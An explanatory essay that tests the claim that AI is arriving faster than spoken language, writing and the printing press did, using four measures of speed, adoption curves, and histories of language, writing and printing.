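# Is AI arriving faster than language, writing and print did? Judging the claim from past technological revolutions

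## The claim and the four things "faster" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a mind, such as answering questions in plain language, writing computer programs or predicting the shapes of proteins. Writers on technology often describe it as the latest in a series of changes in how people store knowledge and pass it on, after spoken language, writing and the printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg got working in Germany in about 1450. They usually claim that each change arrived faster than the one before, so AI will arrive faster still, and people will have less time to adjust than any earlier generation had.

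People use this claim to forecast. A parliament that expects a change to take eighty years can leave most of the work to its successors, and one that expects eight years cannot. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Spoken language, writing and the printing press were each a revolution.
2. Each of them came, or spread, faster than the one before.
3. AI belongs to the same series.
4. Therefore AI is coming faster than they did, and it is a revolutionary change rather than an evolutionary one.

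Someone could grant all three premises without accepting the conclusion, because it extrapolates from a very short series. Three past events have only two gaps between them, so the claim that the gaps were shrinking before AI rests on one comparison. A claim about how long each change took to spread has slightly more evidence, with three durations and two comparisons. The differences are probably too large to be due to chance, but so few points are little help in predicting the next one.

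The conclusion also combines two separate ideas, that AI will change society quickly and that it will break with history. Evolutionary change here means the accumulation of small steps at a roughly steady rate, not biological evolution. Revolutionary change either departs sharply from the earlier rate or alters how society works within a short time. Suppose each item on the list did arrive ten times faster than the one before. An AI revolution ten times faster than print would then alter society quickly but fit the existing trend exactly. A more regular acceleration therefore strengthens the case that AI will be fast but weakens the case that it is a break with history, and people who make the argument usually want to claim both.

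### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

The series is older than today's AI. In *Post-Gutenberg Galaxy*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) counted speech, writing and print as three revolutions and announced a fourth, "skywriting", his name for scholars trading ideas over computer networks at close to the pace of conversation. To count as a revolution, a new medium had to change how people think in kind, not only in degree. Speech let people state propositions, writing preserved the propositions without the speaker, and print preserved them without the scribe. Harnad excluded the typewriter, the photocopier and the telephone as refinements, and he admitted that a purist might exclude print for the same reason.

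The gaps after print depend on which technologies are counted. Harnad's *Post-Gutenberg Galaxy* dates language to hundreds of thousands of years ago and writing to tens of thousands. The usual date for writing is a little over 5,000 years ago, but the gaps shrink on either figure. Gutenberg came about 540 years before the essay. If computer networks are the fourth revolution, AI is the fifth and comes only a few decades later. If AI is the fourth, it comes more than five centuries after print. Counting the telegraph and the telephone splits that period into several short gaps. The argument therefore needs a rule for which technologies count, chosen without regard to the result.

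Harnad's writing on speed is mostly about how quickly people exchange messages. He thought speech runs at about the natural pace of thought, writing slowed people down, and networks could restore the pace. How fast a medium carries messages is separate from how fast people adopt it. For example, a letter-writing public could take centuries to form and then exchange letters weekly.

One widely repeated recent comparison leaves out language, writing and print. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, told *The Guardian* that the coming change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. In a later conversation at Stanford University, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis dropped the "maybe". He spoke of a decade instead of a century, multiplied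 the two tens to get a hundred Industrial Revolutions, and said even that was probably an underestimate.

In a podcast interview, Hassabis applied the comparison to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work, rather than to today's AI. He gave AGI a very good chance of arriving within five years, but also called AI "a bit overhyped" for the year ahead, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The figure of a hundred is an average rate, ten times the change in a tenth of the time. Only the decade can really be checked, because there is no agreed unit for the size of the change. Hassabis could also be right about the decade even if the argument from a trend running from language through print fails, because he relies on only one past case, the Industrial Revolution.

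The objections concern different premises. The historian Ada Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, argues that people have lived in an information revolution for twenty generations, and that no part of it came all at once. Print, in her account, began with bulky Bibles in 1450, followed by pocket-sized books forty years later and networks of pamphleteers twenty years after that. If she is right, "the printing press" on the list covers a series of smaller changes, and any single date for it is a matter of choice. Yet she also writes that the present revolution "will be faster", so a reader can reject the list and still accept the part of the conclusion about speed.

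Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist writing in Daily Maverick, accepts that AI is arriving faster but disputes that it is special. By his count, which he calls unscientific, 19 current technologies each deserve comparison with Gutenberg's press, including AI, gene editing and robotics. If 19 revolutions are under way at once, the gap between one and the next is close to zero, and we can learn little about AI from it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claim of speed in "AI as Normal Technology" and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.

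### Paradigm shifts and general-purpose technologies

People who call AI a revolution often call it a paradigm shift too. The phrase comes from the 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, he used "paradigm" broadly for everything the scientists in a field share (theories, values, instruments, techniques) and narrowly for a model piece of work, such as Newton's *Principia*, that later scientists imitate. During what Kuhn called normal science, researchers solve puzzles inside the shared framework and ignore or explain away results that do not fit. When enough troublesome results accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the framework and may replace it, which is a paradigm shift.

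Revolution in this sense does not depend on speed. Revolutionary periods, in the encyclopedia's summary, "are not merely periods of accelerated progress" but differ in kind from normal science. Scientists revise what they believed instead of adding to it, and they can lose explanations that the old framework gave them. A revolution of this kind could take a century. Kuhn also did not treat evolution as the opposite of revolution. He thought that science improves roughly as organisms do, by responding to present problems and not by heading for a final truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes his late move to an evolutionary philosophy of science.

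The loose use of "paradigm" began with Kuhn himself, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman criticised him for it in 1970. Since then people have stretched "paradigm shift" to cover any major change of method or technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it this way when he argues that paradigm shifts are coming faster and faster. AI may well be a paradigm shift in this loose sense, but the phrase then means little more than "big change". To call AI a paradigm shift in the strict sense, one has to name the shared framework it has replaced and the community that used to hold it.

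Economists have a more useful term. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set it out in a paper that circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions; electricity is the standard example. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six identifying marks:

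- It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers help engineers design the next chips.
- It makes possible inventions that are not part of it, as electricity did the computer.
- Some of those inventions change social, political and economic structures.
- It has no close substitute.
- It has applications across much or all of the economy.
- It starts out crude, usually with few uses, and grows more complex.

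Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave productivity growth off the list, since it may or may not follow. They count the printing press, although it has only one generic use, because that use has applications across the whole economy. Other economists recognise only two or three such technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, more controversially, computers.

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category of general-purpose technology picks out anything important. He points out that the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and changed very little. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows a single-purpose machine to matter. This answers the objection about the pen, but it concedes Field's point about the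 cotton gin, that importance and generality are different properties. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore does not establish that it is a revolution.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't mean it is arriving fast, either. Bekar and colleagues write that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no clear moment when it became one. AI could take just as long to acquire all six marks.

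Spoken language fits the economists' category badly, which is a problem for the premise that language, writing, print and AI form one series. Harnad noted that injuries to particular areas on the left side of the brain damage speech specifically. He took this as a sign that evolution had built language into the brain, whereas reading and writing were probably skills that people learned with the brains they already had. The speed at which a species changes over many thousands of years is not obviously the same quantity as the rate at which businesses buy a machine.

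### Four measures of speed

When someone says that one technology came faster than another, they may have any of four lengths of time in mind:

- The gap is the number of years between one milestone and the next, where a milestone is an event that someone has listed as a major turning point in history.
- Development time runs from a breakthrough to the first usable product.
- Spread time runs from the first usable product to use by a stated share of people or firms.
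- Time to effect runs from the first usable product to a measurable change in output, work or institutions.

An imaginary example shows how far these can diverge. A soil reader is a hand-held device that measures how much fertiliser each patch of a field needs. A laboratory finds the principle in 1970, but nobody can make a device that survives mud until 2000, when the first one goes on sale. It is cheap, and half of all farms own one by 2004. Yields do not rise until 2025, because farmers first have to replace their spreading machines and renegotiate their supply contracts. A self-steering tractor, also imaginary, follows a different path. The breakthrough comes in 1985 and the first sale in 1995. The tractor has a measurable effect on output by 2005, because the biggest farms buy first, and half of all farms own one by 2015. On some historian's list of milestones, the one before the tractor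 falls in 1960.

| Measure | Self-steering tractor | Soil reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gap since the previous milestone | 35 years | 5 years |
| Development time | 10 years | 30 years |
| Spread time, to half of farms | 20 years | 4 years |
| Time to effect | 10 years | 25 years |

The soil reader spread five times as fast as the tractor but took three times as long to develop. Someone arguing that farm technology is speeding up will quote the gap and the spread time, while an opponent will quote the other two measures, and both will be using correct numbers.

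The gap is also the easiest of the four measures to change by dating the milestones differently. The table dates each milestone by its first sale. If it used the breakthrough, the soil reader (1970) would come 15 years before the tractor (1985). If it used the effect, the gap would be 20 years. A technology like the computer became general-purpose at no particular moment, so there is no obvious date to choose.

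Real comparisons often switch measures partway through. Sidley writes in Daily Maverick that the printing press took decades to spread across Europe and centuries to take root in different disciplines, whereas new applications now arrive in years, months and in some cases days. The figures for the press are a spread time and something like a time to effect, while the figure for the present is closer to a development time. All of them may be accurate, but comparing them doesn't show a speed-up, because they measure different things. Comparing the soil reader's four years of spreading with the tractor's ten years of development has the same problem.

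Hassabis's "decade instead of a century" is best read as a time to effect, since he is describing how long the whole transformation will take. He complained, in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, that economists keep asking him where AI appears in gross domestic product (GDP). They are also asking about time to effect, but for the AI that exists now. Evidence of fast adoption would not answer their question, because people could adopt AI quickly while GDP stays flat.

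Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) provide a theoretical basis for that last point in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*. They modelled a technology that different sectors adopt one after another. Each adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle, and a period of sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. Halfway through, an observer in such an economy could see the technology spreading steadily without lasting growth.

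The choice of measure can decide which of two technologies looks more impressive, even with the same data. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares how the American economy reacted to electricity and to information technology. Electricity was adopted more widely. Information technology looked more "revolutionary" as a technology, and its price was still falling steeply, but productivity slowed more in its era.

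### The S-curve, and what counts as use

Spread time needs more care than the other measures, because adoption rarely runs at a constant pace. It often follows a logistic curve, or S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off as the supply of likely adopters runs out. The formula is

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The midpoint t0 is the year in which adoption reaches half of K, and r is a yearly rate that sets how steep the curve is. We can measure the steep part as the time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of K. At 10%, the exponential term equals 9, which puts that point ln(9)/r years before the midpoint. At 90%, the term equals 1/9, which puts that point ln(9)/r years after the midpoint. The climb therefore takes 2 ln(9)/r years, or ln(81)/r, which is about 4.39/r. It takes about ten years if r is 0.44 a year,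 and about twenty if r is half that.

This figure leaves out the long, flat start of the curve. At r = 0.44, going from 1% to 10% of K takes another five and a half years, and a technology may stay below 1% for much longer. Spread time includes this early period because it counts from the first usable product, so it would be unfair to compare one technology's full spread time with only the steep part of another's.

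The result doesn't depend on the ceiling, K, either. A device that only one firm in ten will ever want can climb its own curve as fast as one that nine in ten will want. Worse, we cannot tell the two apart from early data, so anyone who fits an S-curve to the first few years of a new technology is mostly guessing K. Suppose both curves have r = 0.44, but one has a ceiling of 10% and a midpoint in 2010, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint in 2015. In 2005 the shares are 1.0% and 1.1%, a difference that an ordinary survey would miss. They are 5% and 9% in 2010, and 9% and 45% in 2015.

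An adoption share also depends on whether it counts those who have tried a technology or those who rely on it. Each group grows along its own curve, with its own ceiling and midpoint. Half of all farms owned a soil reader by 2004, but perhaps only one in twenty had stopped checking its readings against the old method. The device had therefore reached either half of farms or one in twenty in four years, depending on the measure. Trying a technology takes little effort, and with free software it takes a few minutes. Relying on it requires retraining people, rewriting contracts and letting the old method lapse, and this work has to happen before output changes. The time to effect therefore probably depends much more on the curve for reliance than on the curve for trial.

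A rough test of reliance is what would stop working if the technology vanished overnight. Bekar and colleagues apply much the same test when they require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitute. Without electricity, for example, most of the systems that run on it could not function. A survey that asks people whether they have ever used a product measures something much weaker than reliance, and will nearly always make adoption look faster.

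## Dating spoken language and writing

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers date language indirectly, from when human populations separated, how ancient ears and throats were built, and when people began to make beads and engravings. Most of their dates fall between 50,000 and 500,000 years ago. Writing is easier to date because people wrote on clay, which lasts. But how long writing took to develop and to have any effect depends heavily on which events one counts as the start and end.

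### Rival dates for language

Genetic evidence gives a latest possible date for the human capacity for language. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the capacity existed before the earliest split among living people, which separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else. If it had evolved after the split, some population today should lack it or communicate in a fundamentally different way, but none does, and every known human population has a full language. To date the split, the team collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. The studies' low estimates range from 53,000 to 178,000 years ago, and their high estimates from 110,000 to 210,000. From the medians, the team settled on about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

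The capacity could be much older than that, and people may not have used it for talking at first. The linguist Riny Huybregts thinks that language began as a system for private thought and that speech came later. The reasoning also depends on a clean split, because if the two populations still interbred occasionally, a useful gene that arose after the split could have reached both. The date is an estimate of when the populations split and isn't specific to language. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* applies the same argument to music and gets the same date.

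The case for a much earlier date rests mostly on anatomy. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals already had something close to modern speech about half a million years ago. Their main evidence is this:

- Scans of five skulls from Spain, about 500,000 years old, point to hearing tuned to the frequencies of speech, where chimpanzees hear relatively poorly.
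- Neanderthals and modern humans both have a widened channel in the spine for the nerves that control breathing, which speakers need for long, controlled breaths. A well-preserved *Homo erectus* skeleton lacks it.
- The Neanderthal hyoid, a small bone that anchors the tongue, looks essentially modern.
- Neanderthals had the same two human-specific changes in the protein made by FOXP2, a gene that people need for normal speech.

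Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall (2013), in *Neanderthal language?*, rejected all this as a selective reading of ambiguous evidence. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as language. Dediu and Levinson mean the whole set of abilities that connect sound to meaning, including the throat and breathing. Berwick and colleagues mean an internal system of syntax, meaning and sound structure, which bones don't preserve. Tools aren't conclusive evidence of it either. *The mystery of language evolution* points out that people could have made complex stone tools, controlled fire and buried their dead without modern minds. There is therefore decent evidence for dating speech to half a million years ago, but very little for any date for grammar.

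Recent genetic evidence gives some support to an early origin of language. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar et al., 2026) examines stretches of DNA that changed rapidly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from Neanderthals about 600,000 years ago. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome. In 350 American children, a genetic score explained 3.7% of the differences in sentence repetition without variants from these stretches and 7.7% with them. The variants had no detectable link with non-verbal intelligence. Much larger samples also showed small associations with verbal abilities. These results are consistent with an early origin but don't prove one, because DNA that affects language today may have had a different function 600,000 years ago.

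The late date for spoken language comes from archaeology. Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, observed that undisputed art, standardised bone tools, fishing and elaborate graves all appear between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Brains had reached roughly their present size more than 100,000 years earlier, so he proposed a change in how they were organised. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), he suggested that a mutation caused this change and might have produced modern spoken language. He admitted that the idea "isn't testable" at present, because skulls do not preserve the brain's wiring.

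McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, replied that many items on Klein's list appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. They argued that people developed modern behaviour piece by piece, and that the apparent revolution came from researchers paying too much attention to Europe. Klein answered in Stanford Magazine that barbed bone points from a 90,000-year-old site in the Congo might have moved down from a younger layer, and he asked why such finds were so few if people had long been able to make them. He said numerous modern artefacts indisputably much older than 45,000 years would change his mind.

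Archaeologists have since found a good many. At Blombos Cave in South Africa alone they have reported shell beads, a 100,000-year-old workshop for processing ochre and a 73,000-year-old drawing. The genetic support for Klein went the same way. Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* presented a 2002 study of FOXP2 as backing for his mutation, but geneticists later found the variant in Neanderthal DNA, as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* recounts. (A nearby stretch of DNA that regulates the gene does differ between Neanderthals and most living people, with unknown effects.)

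Even a real burst of art would be weak evidence for a new kind of brain. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a cultural model in which one invention makes others easier, producing sudden bursts without biological change. Dediu and Levinson add that the first people to settle the Americas left nothing like the art of Ice Age Europe, yet nobody doubts that they could talk. According to *A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution*, Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky, who support a recent origin, have also moved their date for language from just over 50,000 years ago to as much as 200,000.

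Fifty thousand years now looks too recent for the origin of language. The safest reading is that the capacity for language is at least 135,000 years old, and half a million years is plausible for speech. Language Log's *The origin of human language* summarises Daniel Everett's claim that *Homo erectus* was equipped to speak 1.5 million years ago. A forecaster who starts a series with a single date for language is choosing from a range in which the largest estimate is more than ten times the smallest.

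### How long a gene takes to spread

If language needed new genes, it could arrive no faster than those genes could spread by inheritance. The standard calculation is for a single favourable mutation that spreads until everybody has it, which geneticists call a selective sweep.

Let *s* be the gene's advantage, so that s = 0.01 means that each copy leaves 1% more copies in the next generation than its rival does. Let N be the number of people. Each person carries two copies, so there are 2N in all, and a new mutation starts as one of them. Its odds, meaning copies that have the mutation divided by copies that don't, begin at about 1 to 2N and have to reach about 2N to 1. The odds grow by a factor of about exp(s) each generation. Multiplying them by (2N)² therefore takes

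(2/s) ln(2N) generations,

the figure that *A coalescent model for the effect of advantageous mutations* gives. With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, ln(20,000) is about 9.9, and the sweep takes about 1,980 generations. At 25 years to a generation, that is roughly 50,000 years.

| Advantage, s | Population, N | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,520 | 38,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,980 | 50,000 |
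| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 73,000 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 495,000 |

Halving the advantage doubles the time, but population size matters little because it enters through a logarithm. *Sweeps in time* gives a shorter estimate of 2 ln(2Ns)/s, about 1,060 generations or 26,000 years. Most new mutations die out by chance within a few generations, and those that survive tend to have spread faster than average at the start, which the simple calculation ignores. A gene that helps only people with two copies spreads more slowly. The formula for that case in *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance* (2010) gives about 2,860 generations, or 72,000 years, for the same s and N.

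An advantage of 1% is realistic. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, measured selection directly, using DNA from 15,836 ancient people. At the 479 places in the genome with the strongest evidence of selection, the median advantage or disadvantage was 0.86%. Typical selection is probably weaker than that, since weak selection is harder to detect. Selection also rarely stays constant long enough to finish a sweep. One variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to 9% of copies over about 6,000 years, then fell to 3%. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* reports that selection for the gene that lets European adults digest milk was strong until about 100 generations ago, then dropped off.

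The gene spreads along the same logistic S-curve as technology adoption, with s in place of r and time counted in generations. Its share of copies takes 4.39/s generations to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 439 generations, or about 11,000 years, when s is 0.01. Klein's burst of new behaviour lasted about as long, roughly 10,000 years, so this calculation alone doesn't rule out his mutation. But the mutation would have had to arise some 20,000 years before the burst and still spread into populations that had already separated.

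The calculation is for a single new gene, but the results of Casten and colleagues suggest that language depends on many genes. Selection can act on many already common variants at once, making each slightly more or less frequent. This might change a population's average ability sooner than one new mutation could spread through it. Fifty thousand years is therefore only a rough timescale and doesn't date any particular event.

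Learning works on a different scale because people can learn from anyone, not only from their parents. Suppose one person knows a technique, and everyone who knows it teaches one new person a year. The number of people who know it doubles annually and passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year. In practice, habits change more slowly. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

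Perreault compared 573 measured rates of change in features of artefacts, such as arrowhead width and pot thickness, with 503 rates for animal bodies. Over a single year the typical changes were close, 2.2% for artefacts and 1.4% for animals. Over a thousand years they were 42% and 6%. Perreault also found that measured rates are higher over short intervals, partly because reversals cancel out over long ones. Archaeologists usually measure recent periods over shorter intervals, so at least part of the apparent speed-up in human culture comes from the shorter intervals.

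### Whether language belongs on the list

The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry put language in very different company from the printing press. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), they looked for the points at which life changed the way it stores and passes on information, often because units that used to reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. They listed eight:

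- from single replicating molecules to groups of them inside compartments;
- from separate genes to genes linked in chromosomes;
- from RNA doing every job to DNA and proteins sharing the work;
- from simple cells to cells with a nucleus;
- from cloning to sex;
- from single-celled life to animals, plants and fungi;
- from solitary animals to colonies with sterile workers;
- from primate societies to human societies, with language.

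Language is the last transition on this list and the first on the list that runs through print to AI. Both lists are about information, so there is some reason to combine them. But the earlier transitions happened by natural selection, mostly over many millions of years, while the later inventions spread because people taught or bought them. The speed-up between language and writing is therefore largely due to the change from inheriting to learning. That change happened once, so it gives no reason to expect another speed-up of similar size after print.

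The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in Pirelli's *The Next Cognitive Revolution*, agrees with Harnad that speech is part of human biology and writing is not. He notes that thousands of languages still have no written form. Everett disagrees and treats language itself as an invention that people learn. If he is right, language belongs on a list of technologies, but its date would be 1.5 million years ago, which is even less certain than the other dates.

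Individual languages, as opposed to the capacity for them, can appear very quickly. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils, who had no common language, created a new sign language within about a generation. Any timing of "language" therefore has to specify which of the two it covers. For the capacity, only the gap to the next milestone can be measured even roughly, because the other three measures start from a breakthrough or a usable product, and the capacity had neither. Miyagawa and colleagues offer something like a time to effect, the 35,000 years or so between their date for the capacity and the routine use of pigments and ornaments about 100,000 years ago. But theirs is the latest date by which the capacity had emerged, so the true delay could be several times as long.

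### From accounts to texts

Writing began as bookkeeping, at least in Mesopotamia, and took centuries to become a way of recording speech. The approximate dates are as follows.

| Stage | Where | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clay counting tokens | Near East | from 8000 BCE |
| Sealed clay balls, some with marks outside | Mesopotamia and Iran | 3500 BCE |
| Proto-cuneiform accounts | Uruk, southern Iraq | 3300–3200 BCE |
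| Continuous texts | Egypt and Sumer | 2700–2600 BCE |
| First alphabet | Egypt and Sinai | 1900–1800 BCE |
| Oracle-bone inscriptions | Anyang, northern China | 1250 BCE |
| First Mesoamerican writing | Southern Mexico | 900–600 BCE, disputed |

*Before Writing* (1992), by the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, gives the best-known account of the first three stages. For thousands of years, people kept track of grain and animals with small clay tokens shaped like cones, balls and discs. Later they sealed tokens inside hollow clay balls to record a debt or delivery. Nobody could check the contents without breaking the ball, so some accountants pressed the tokens into the wet outer surface before sealing it. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, and a flat lump of clay with the same marks could replace the ball. Scribes later scratched signs into the clay with a pointed tool to show what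 they were counting.

Most specialists accept that the impressed number signs came from tokens, but they are much less sure about the signs for goods. Schmandt-Besserat matched some of those to more elaborate tokens, such as a disc with a cross on it that she read as a sheep. Paul Zimansky objected in a 1993 review that archaeologists have found very few sheep tokens, although sheep appear often in the early tablets. Stephen Lieberman had pointed out in 1980 that the sealed balls held mainly plain tokens. Some of the signs for goods may instead have come from the engraved cylinders that officials rolled across wet clay as seals. In 2024, Kathryn Kelley, Mattia Cartolano and Silvia Ferrara traced several signs to designs on these cylinders. Writing did not simply replace tokens either, since officials of the Assyrian Empire were still using them in the first millennium BCE.

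About nine in ten of the roughly 5,000 surviving Uruk tablets are accounts, with numbers, goods and officials set out in boxes, and most of the rest are word lists for training scribes. The tablets contain so little grammar that scholars still argue over which language the scribes spoke. Builders used rubbish containing many of the tablets to level the ground, so the dates could easily be off by a century.

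Continuous sentences came some 600 years later. An Egyptian seal from about 2700 BCE carries a complete sentence, and by about 2600 BCE Sumerian scribes were copying hymns and proverbs. If writing means a record of what someone said, it dates from nearer 2700 BCE than 3300 BCE. The alphabet came almost a thousand years later. Speakers of a Semitic language in Egypt and Sinai borrowed Egyptian pictures to stand for consonants, so they needed fewer than thirty signs instead of several hundred. Greeks added vowels in about 800 BCE.

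People also invented writing more than once. Mesoamerica had no contact with the Near East, and most specialists think that China's script was independent too. The oracle bones, on which diviners scratched questions for the king's ancestors, already use thousands of signs in full sentences, so earlier Chinese writing has probably rotted away. The oldest possible examples of Mesoamerican writing are disputed, but Maya scribes were writing by about 300 BCE. The date of 3300 BCE therefore applies only to the first invention of writing, and the others came 2,000 or 3,000 years later. The Inca never developed writing, and they ran an empire of perhaps ten million people with records on knotted cords.

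### How many people could read

For most of the history of writing, few people could read. John Baines and Christopher Eyre estimated that about 1% of Egyptians were literate in the age of the pyramids. William Harris, in *Ancient Literacy* (1989), estimated that 5% to 10% of people were literate in classical Athens and its countryside, and less than 10% in the Roman Empire as a whole. The alphabet had made reading far easier to learn by then, so the difficulty of the script can't have been the main obstacle.

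Harris had no census, so he reasoned from the conditions for mass literacy. He argued that it needs cheap texts, widespread schools and an economy with jobs for many readers, all of which the ancient world lacked. Critics, including Mary Beard and the other contributors to *Literacy in the Roman World* (1991), replied that counting readers misses how many people used writing through others. A farmer who could not read still had a lease and a tax receipt, and could pay someone to read them to him. This objection does not much change Harris's percentages, but it separates knowing how to read from depending on documents.

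Worldwide literacy figures begin in 1820. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, reports that about 12% of people aged 15 and over could read and write in 1820, 21% in 1900, 42% in 1960 and 86% in 2015. The early figures depend on a few countries' records and a good deal of estimation. The mid-century figures are also uncertain. UNESCO estimated in 1957 that 43% to 45% of the world's adults were illiterate in about 1950, which would mean that most adults could read ten years before the date of Our World in Data's 42% figure. World literacy reached 50% sometime between the late 1940s and about 1970.

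No single S-curve fits the history of literacy. A logistic curve through 12% in 1820 and 86% in 2015 would pass 39% in 1900, nearly twice the estimate for that year. The same curve puts literacy at 1% in about 1690, though Harris estimates that far more than 1% of Athenians could read two thousand years earlier. Literacy seems to have levelled off at a low rate for as long as only officials, priests, merchants and the rich had much use for it. It rose further when states built schools and print helped make reading matter cheap.

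### Writing's three durations

The development time of writing is too uncertain to use. Writing took about 4,700 years to develop if tokens were the breakthrough and the Uruk accounts were the first usable product, but only 200 or 300 years if the breakthrough was pressing marks into clay. Either figure grows by 600 years if writing counts as usable only once it could record a sentence.

Writing took about 5,200 years to reach half the world's adults. This figure is fairly solid, because moving the start by a century or the finish by twenty years hardly changes it. But it only covers people who could read for themselves. Writing spread much faster among governments. Officials in western Iran were keeping accounts in their own script by about 3100 BCE, within two centuries of writing's appearance in Uruk. The 5,200 years also largely reflect how long states took to provide schools. A fair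 comparison for this figure would be the time until half of all adults can use a new technology unaided.

Time to effect cannot be given as a number. No one has figures for output in the fourth millennium BCE, so we can only look at institutions. Temple and palace officials used the tablets to run large households from the start, which suggests an effect within a generation or two. But Uruk was already a city before anyone there wrote, and officials needed records in large part because of its size, so the institutions may have produced the writing. The oldest surviving law code, from Ur, dates from about 2100 BCE, more than a thousand years after the first accounts. The delay therefore ranges from almost nothing to over a millennium, depending on the institution.

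## Dating the printing press and its effects

Most histories date printing to about 1450, when Gutenberg had a press working in Mainz. By then people in East Asia had been printing for about seven centuries and using movable type for four. The usual date marks one version of the technology in one part of the world, and choosing a different starting point gives a very different estimate of how fast print arrived.

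### Printing before Gutenberg

In woodblock printing, a carver cuts a whole page in relief on a block of wood, and a printer inks the block, lays a sheet of paper over it and rubs the back of the sheet. Buddhists in China, Korea and Japan printed this way by the eighth century. The oldest surviving printed book with a date in it is a Chinese copy of the Diamond Sutra from 868.

Movable type gives each character its own piece, so a printer can take a page apart and reuse the pieces. The Chinese official Shen Kuo described the earliest known set, which a commoner named Bi Sheng made from baked clay in the 1040s. Bi Sheng stuck the pieces to an iron plate with resin and wax, then warmed the plate after printing to free them. Shen wrote that the method was no help for two or three copies but very fast for hundreds or thousands. Korean printers cast their type in metal, and the oldest surviving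 book printed with metal type is the *Jikji*, a Buddhist anthology from 1377, nearly eighty years before Gutenberg's Bible.

Movable type never took over in China as it did in Europe, partly because of the script. A Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters and many copies of the common ones. Around 1300, the official Wang Zhen had about 60,000 wooden pieces cut for a single project. Woodblocks were cheap to carve and needed no press, and a publisher could store them for decades and print a few copies to order. In Korea, the court cast much of the type and used it for small editions. The slow spread of movable type in East Asia did not hold back print, and Chinese publishers had a thriving trade in block-printed books by the twelfth century. Dates for movable type are therefore a poor way to compare how fast print spread in the two regions, because China could mostly do without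 the type that Europe needed.

Gutenberg worked with an alphabet, so he needed only a few hundred different pieces of type. Daily Maverick lists the parts of his system as a press borrowed from winemaking, oil-based ink, a small hand mould for casting letters, and an alloy containing lead, antimony and tin. In the traditional account, a craftsman cut each letter once in hard metal and used it to stamp a hollow in softer metal. A caster clamped this softer piece into the mould, poured in the alloy and soon had a new letter of exactly the right height. The proportions of the alloy were a trade secret, because the metal had to be hard and keep its shape as it cooled.

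Court records show that Gutenberg was working on something like a printing press in Strasbourg by 1439 and was anxious to keep it secret. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that when one of his partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to dismantle a press and destroy the evidence. His Bible was on sale by 1455, about 16 years later, but the invention may have taken longer to complete. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Adrienne Fairhall analysed a papal bull that Gutenberg printed in 1456 and found hundreds of versions of each letter, whereas a permanent mould should have produced near-identical ones. He may have been casting only a few letters at a time, in which case other printers finished the invention.

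Counting from Bi Sheng instead gives a development time of more than 400 years. But nobody has found evidence that Gutenberg knew of Asian type, and as far as we know, no one was trying to build a press like his for most of those centuries.

### Towns, books and prices

Using three catalogues of early printing, Dittmar counts 205 European cities where printers had set up presses by 1500. Daily Maverick gives 250 to 280 towns. Both figures could be right, because Dittmar leaves out monasteries and towns that never reached 5,000 inhabitants between 1000 and 1800, and counts Westminster as part of London.

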